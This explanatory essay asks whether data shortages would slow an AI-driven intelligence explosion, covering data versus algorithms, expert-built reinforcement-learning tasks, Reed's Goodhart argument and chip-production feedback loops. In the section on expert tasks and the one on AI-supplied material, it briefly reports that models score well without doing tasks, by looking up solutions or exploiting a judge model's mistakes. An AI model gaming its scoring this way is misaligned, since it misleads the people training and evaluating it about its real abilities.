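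He offered this as a view from experience, without detailed evidence, and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same computing power. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han later ran a similar test, which they describe in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. Newer data cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both cut it by a factor of about 15, not the 44 that multiplying the two would give, so the gains overlapped.

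The result supports Millidge, but only for small models. GPT-3, from 2020, used about 30,000 times as much computing as the largest of these runs. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for big models, which can also learn from mediocre text. They also think better designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that can't be measured in small runs.

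Most of the "better data" collections were different selections from the same crawl of the web, and the improvement came from learning how to extract and filter the text. Greenblatt pointed out that automated researchers could test such choices by training models on different selections. Much of the progress in data therefore needed hardly any new observations from outside, which matters for the phase argument. But filtering can't keep improving the data forever, because it draws on a fixed stock of text.

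In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives weight to both better data and the algorithms that Gundlach and colleagues found to work best at large scale. He thinks data better explains the most recent gains he considers, because capabilities rose in a year when training compute grew little. Companies were also buying much more material from human experts that year.

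### Tasks written by experts

Reinforcement learning needs tasks for the model to attempt and a way to score the attempts. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and the start-ups that build these tasks. A start-up might build a working copy of a travel website, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates and a program checks its answer. Mathematics and coding tasks came first, but demand is growing for office tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

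A single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such training environments over the following year. At those prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. OpenAI was expected to spend $19 billion on research computing in 2026, so companies could afford to buy many more.

Quality is harder to buy. Models often find ways to score well without doing the task, for example by looking up the solution, so builders have to revise the scoring many times. Each task must also be hard but possible, because if a model fails or succeeds every time, training has no better attempts to reinforce. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The interviewees generally found it easier to hire experts than to manage them and check their work.

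The supply of experts can run short too. The July 2026 Transformer article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company builds tasks that train models to resist malicious instructions. He needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems, but can hire only a limited number. He warns that people who build tasks too quickly will "just produce slop". Mechanize's *Sweatshop data is over* similarly calls experts' unwritten knowledge the bottleneck to further progress, though Mechanize sells training environments and so has an interest in making that claim.

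Companies can shorten part of this wait by hiring more people. According to Mechanize, one engineer typically spends a week building an environment around one failure seen in a leading model. Fixing 10,000 failures would take one engineer about 200 years, but 200 engineers could do it in a year. If some failures only appeared after the company had trained a model on the earlier fixes, though, no number of engineers could fix them all in a week.

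### Training material that AI can supply

AI already generates much of its own training material in mathematics and coding, where a program can discard the wrong answers. Self-play needs even less from people. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. But it had the exact rules of chess, so its practice games matched real ones. Nobody has a program that simulates a negotiation or a living cell that accurately. MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat* summarises a talk in which Shuchao Bi, a researcher at Meta, similarly said that practice is efficient where a perfect simulator exists, as in coding and mathematics, and blocked in fields such as biology where simulation is impossible or too inaccurate.

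A company can also train a model on a stronger model's answers. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier language model's capabilities using about 3% of the training compute. This method transfers existing capabilities with little compute, but somebody has to train the stronger model first.

The evidence for environments that AI builds is weaker. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, Greenblatt expected AI to have an effect, probably a substantial one, on building them. But a researcher told Barber and Denain that many people have AI write website clones that are too buggy to be useful. For tasks without a clear right answer, *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026) describes using scoring rubrics, simulated tools, and other models as judges. These methods widen the range of tasks a model can be trained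 on, but the model can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

Records from deployed systems have been useful mainly in coding. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can turn its users' work into training tasks, and Anthropic learns from its own programmers' use of Claude. A company that wants similar records from a hospital or a bank must first get permission to collect them.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) addresses the harder problem of where better data would come from once AI surpasses the people who now write it. AI could think about a problem for a long time, then train its successor to give the improved answer quickly. Forethought accepts that making better data from scratch is harder than recording what experts know, but argues that this would slow every step by roughly the same proportion, so progress could still accelerate.

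Suppose that successive improvements would take 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on, each three-quarters as long as the one before. The whole series would take 48 months. If the lack of human data made every step 50% longer, the series would take 72 months but still accelerate. The acceleration would disappear if the lack of data multiplied the length of each step by a factor that grew by a third from one step to the next. Each step would then take as long as the one before, and if the factor grew any faster, progress would slow down. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant factor but no measurements of it.

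### The Goodhart Singularity

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. Reed thinks an AI that improved itself against tests inside a data centre would keep getting better at the tests without getting much better at running a company or designing a weapon.

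He argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice. For most jobs, AI companies have writing about the work but no record of people doing it, so training a model on that writing is like trying to teach AlphaZero chess from commentary instead of games. A more efficient learner doesn't help if there is nothing relevant to learn from. Simulations don't help either, because an AI that doesn't understand a job can't tell whether its simulation is accurate. He concludes that companies must put AI to work in the real economy and learn from the results.

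Reed's key premise is that "arduous interaction with the real world in serial time" is the only source of the problems an AI needs to practise on. This is false as a general rule, since AI has become superhuman at board games and proved famous theorems without such interaction. Reed himself makes an exception for coding, where the product is the text itself. The premise is more plausible for skills whose results depend on other people or on physical things, but even there it combines two claims, that AI needs real problems and that it needs time, and the evidence for each is different.

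The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took decades to develop, partly because developers had to keep each round of testing safe, while a similar approach learned to play games in hours. But a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. That figure understates the experience involved, because the teenager has also spent some sixteen years learning how objects and people move, but it still shows that a good learner needs little practice at the particular job.

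Forethought's main reply to this kind of argument is that AI researchers could invent such a learner inside the data centre. The AlphaZero learning method can master both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess is no good at Go. The Transformer, designed for text, also works for images and sound. Forethought expects a method developed on a wide range of computer tasks to work for physical tasks too, with tests on some real ones as a check.

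These examples show that a learning method can transfer to a new field, but not that it can work without data from that field. AlphaZero still had to play Go to learn Go, and Transformers learned about images from images. People are a better example, since they learn new jobs quickly with a brain suited to hunting and gathering. But that brain evolved over millions of years in the physical world.

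The time needed to collect the missing data depends on how efficiently AI learns. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras, AI would have 300 years of experience to learn from within four months. That is 100 times what a person would need to learn a job that takes three years to learn. But if AI needed 10,000 times as much experience as a person, the same 1,000 people would have to record for more than 30 years, or 100,000 people for four months.

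Reed is less optimistic about such recordings. He told Transformer that even if every employee of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, wore a camera and narrated their work, AI companies would need months of data to begin. He expects the first attempt to fail and the delays to add up to years. Businesses may also refuse to let AI companies record their work. Forethought notes that suppliers of AI tools now win customers by promising never to train on customers' data. It expects AI companies to overcome this by paying well or by training a separate model for each customer. It guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion in software, though this depends on many people agreeing to help AI replace them.

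Short jobs depend less on serial time than Reed suggests, and long jobs depend on it more. A million copies of an AI, each doing one hour of customer support a day, would gather as much experience in a day as 500 people do in a year of full-time work, and could pool it overnight. But no number of copies could find out today how a five-year business plan turns out. *Examining intuitions around discontinuity driven by recursive self improvement (RSI)*, another forum discussion, adds that very long-range plans offer few chances for feedback, and that lessons from one plan may not apply to the next.

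Reed also argues that some data don't exist until a product reaches the market, because customers reveal what they want by choosing. This does limit simulation, but human founders don't have those data in advance either. An AI could match or beat them without knowing how the market will respond. The missing data would only stop it from being right nearly every time.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

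Even if Reed is right, AI research itself could still speed up. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could therefore get better at AI research ever faster while its ability to manage a factory improved slowly.

Their condition for broad capabilities to accelerate as well can be written as

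E + s > 1.

Here E is the percentage by which algorithmic progress speeds up when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The spillover is the broad capability gained from each 1% of extra efficiency, and s is the percentage change in the spillover when efficiency rises by 1%. If the spillover stays constant, s is 0 and both kinds of capability accelerate together. If a lack of outside data shrinks the spillover, s is negative.

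Suppose E is 1.2 and s is −0.3. After ten doublings of efficiency, algorithms are improving at four times their original growth rate, because 2^(10 × 0.2) = 4. The spillover has shrunk to an eighth of its original value, so broad capabilities are growing at half their original rate. People inside an AI company would therefore see an explosion in algorithmic progress while people outside it saw broad capabilities improve more slowly than before.

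Greenblatt thinks the narrow loop needs little outside data. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, he argues that companies can train AI on thousands of small research tasks, such as improving the training of a tiny model on eight chips. Partial success is visible, since a change that makes training 30% faster is a step towards doubling its speed. He expects skill at these tasks to carry over fairly well to full-size research. Patel replied that ideas such as scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with size, required longer and less obvious investigation than tuning a small model. The weak results of AI agents on open-ended research support Patel's view for now.

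Even the narrow loop may depend on outside data more than it seems. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of human-written explanations and programs. If AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written about it, and a model that needs many examples to learn may be worse at using the new design than the old one. Forethought calls this the paradigm tax. AI could write its own textbooks and practice problems, though models often learn less from synthetic text than from human writing. Forethought expects the paradigm tax and the shortage of high-quality data together to at most double the time an explosion takes, but this is a judgement rather than an estimate from data.

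The most important route from narrow to broad ability would be a better learning method. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI trying only to raise its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. It would then need much less outside data, and the spillover into other fields would grow instead of shrinking. A slower route is for a company to sell excellent coding tools and use the income to buy expert data in other fields. Wider use of its products also produces more records.

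Companies' spending suggests that they don't expect models to gain broad ability without targeted training. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, points out that a supply chain exists to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He finds this hard to reconcile with the belief that AI will soon learn on the job as people do. This is only modest evidence, because a company that expected to have AI that learns better in three years would still want to sell useful products in the meantime.

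### Chips and factories

Better software can get more from existing chips, but new chips still have to be manufactured. For each of three feedback loops, the table gives the delay and an estimate of how far the loop could go before reaching physical limits, both from a paper by Davidson and colleagues. The last column gives gains in effective compute, from chips and algorithms together.

| Loop | Slowest physical or computing step | Delay | Possible gain |
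|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new top model | About 3 months | A trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Fitting new technology into factories and making a stock of chips | Many months | A further million-fold |
| Chip production | Building new factories | Years | A further 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

The estimates of these gains are very rough. Effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year when they were made, so the software loop alone would have room for about 12 years of progress at that pace. If that is right, software could improve enormously before it needed better hardware, but it could also run out of easy improvements long before it reached any physical limit.

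The delays vary within each loop. A factory can begin making a new chip design within weeks if the design suits its existing machines. Making as many of the new chips as there are old ones takes longer. Davidson and colleagues estimate about 12 months, but at the newer growth rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, it takes about seven. If AI designed a chip that was twice as fast and factories switched to it at once, total computing power would triple after seven months. It would have doubled with the old chip, so the new design would have added only 50%.

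Improving the factory's machines takes longer still. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. If AI designed a better one, ASML would still have to build and test it, and chipmakers would have to install it. New materials can take even longer. Engineers can simulate parts of this work, but they need physical experiments to learn whether a process works, so AI can't get the quick, automatic feedback it gets in coding.

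The data bottleneck also makes the hardware loops slower to start. Chip engineers don't work at AI companies, and much of what they know passes from master to apprentice. To automate chip research, AI companies would first have to persuade chipmakers to share this knowledge. Robots would then have to take over mining, construction and factory work before AI could expand chip production without people.

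Once these loops were running, however, they would be hard to stop. If robots can build more robots and factories, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in their design makes growth accelerate. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of eventual acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three loops, leaving aside regulation and conflict. Fruit flies, whose brains are in effect small computers, can double in number in about a day. That doesn't show that anyone could soon copy chip factories as quickly, and a fly's brain can't run other software.

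One scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible closely resembles the phase argument. Software improves rapidly by a factor of about a thousand and then slows, and progress speeds up again only as better chips and more factories arrive. Progress could still continue during the slow period. If investors kept paying for chips while software gains slowed, factories already planned would keep adding to the supply, and at the current rate researchers would have more than ten times as much computing power after two years.
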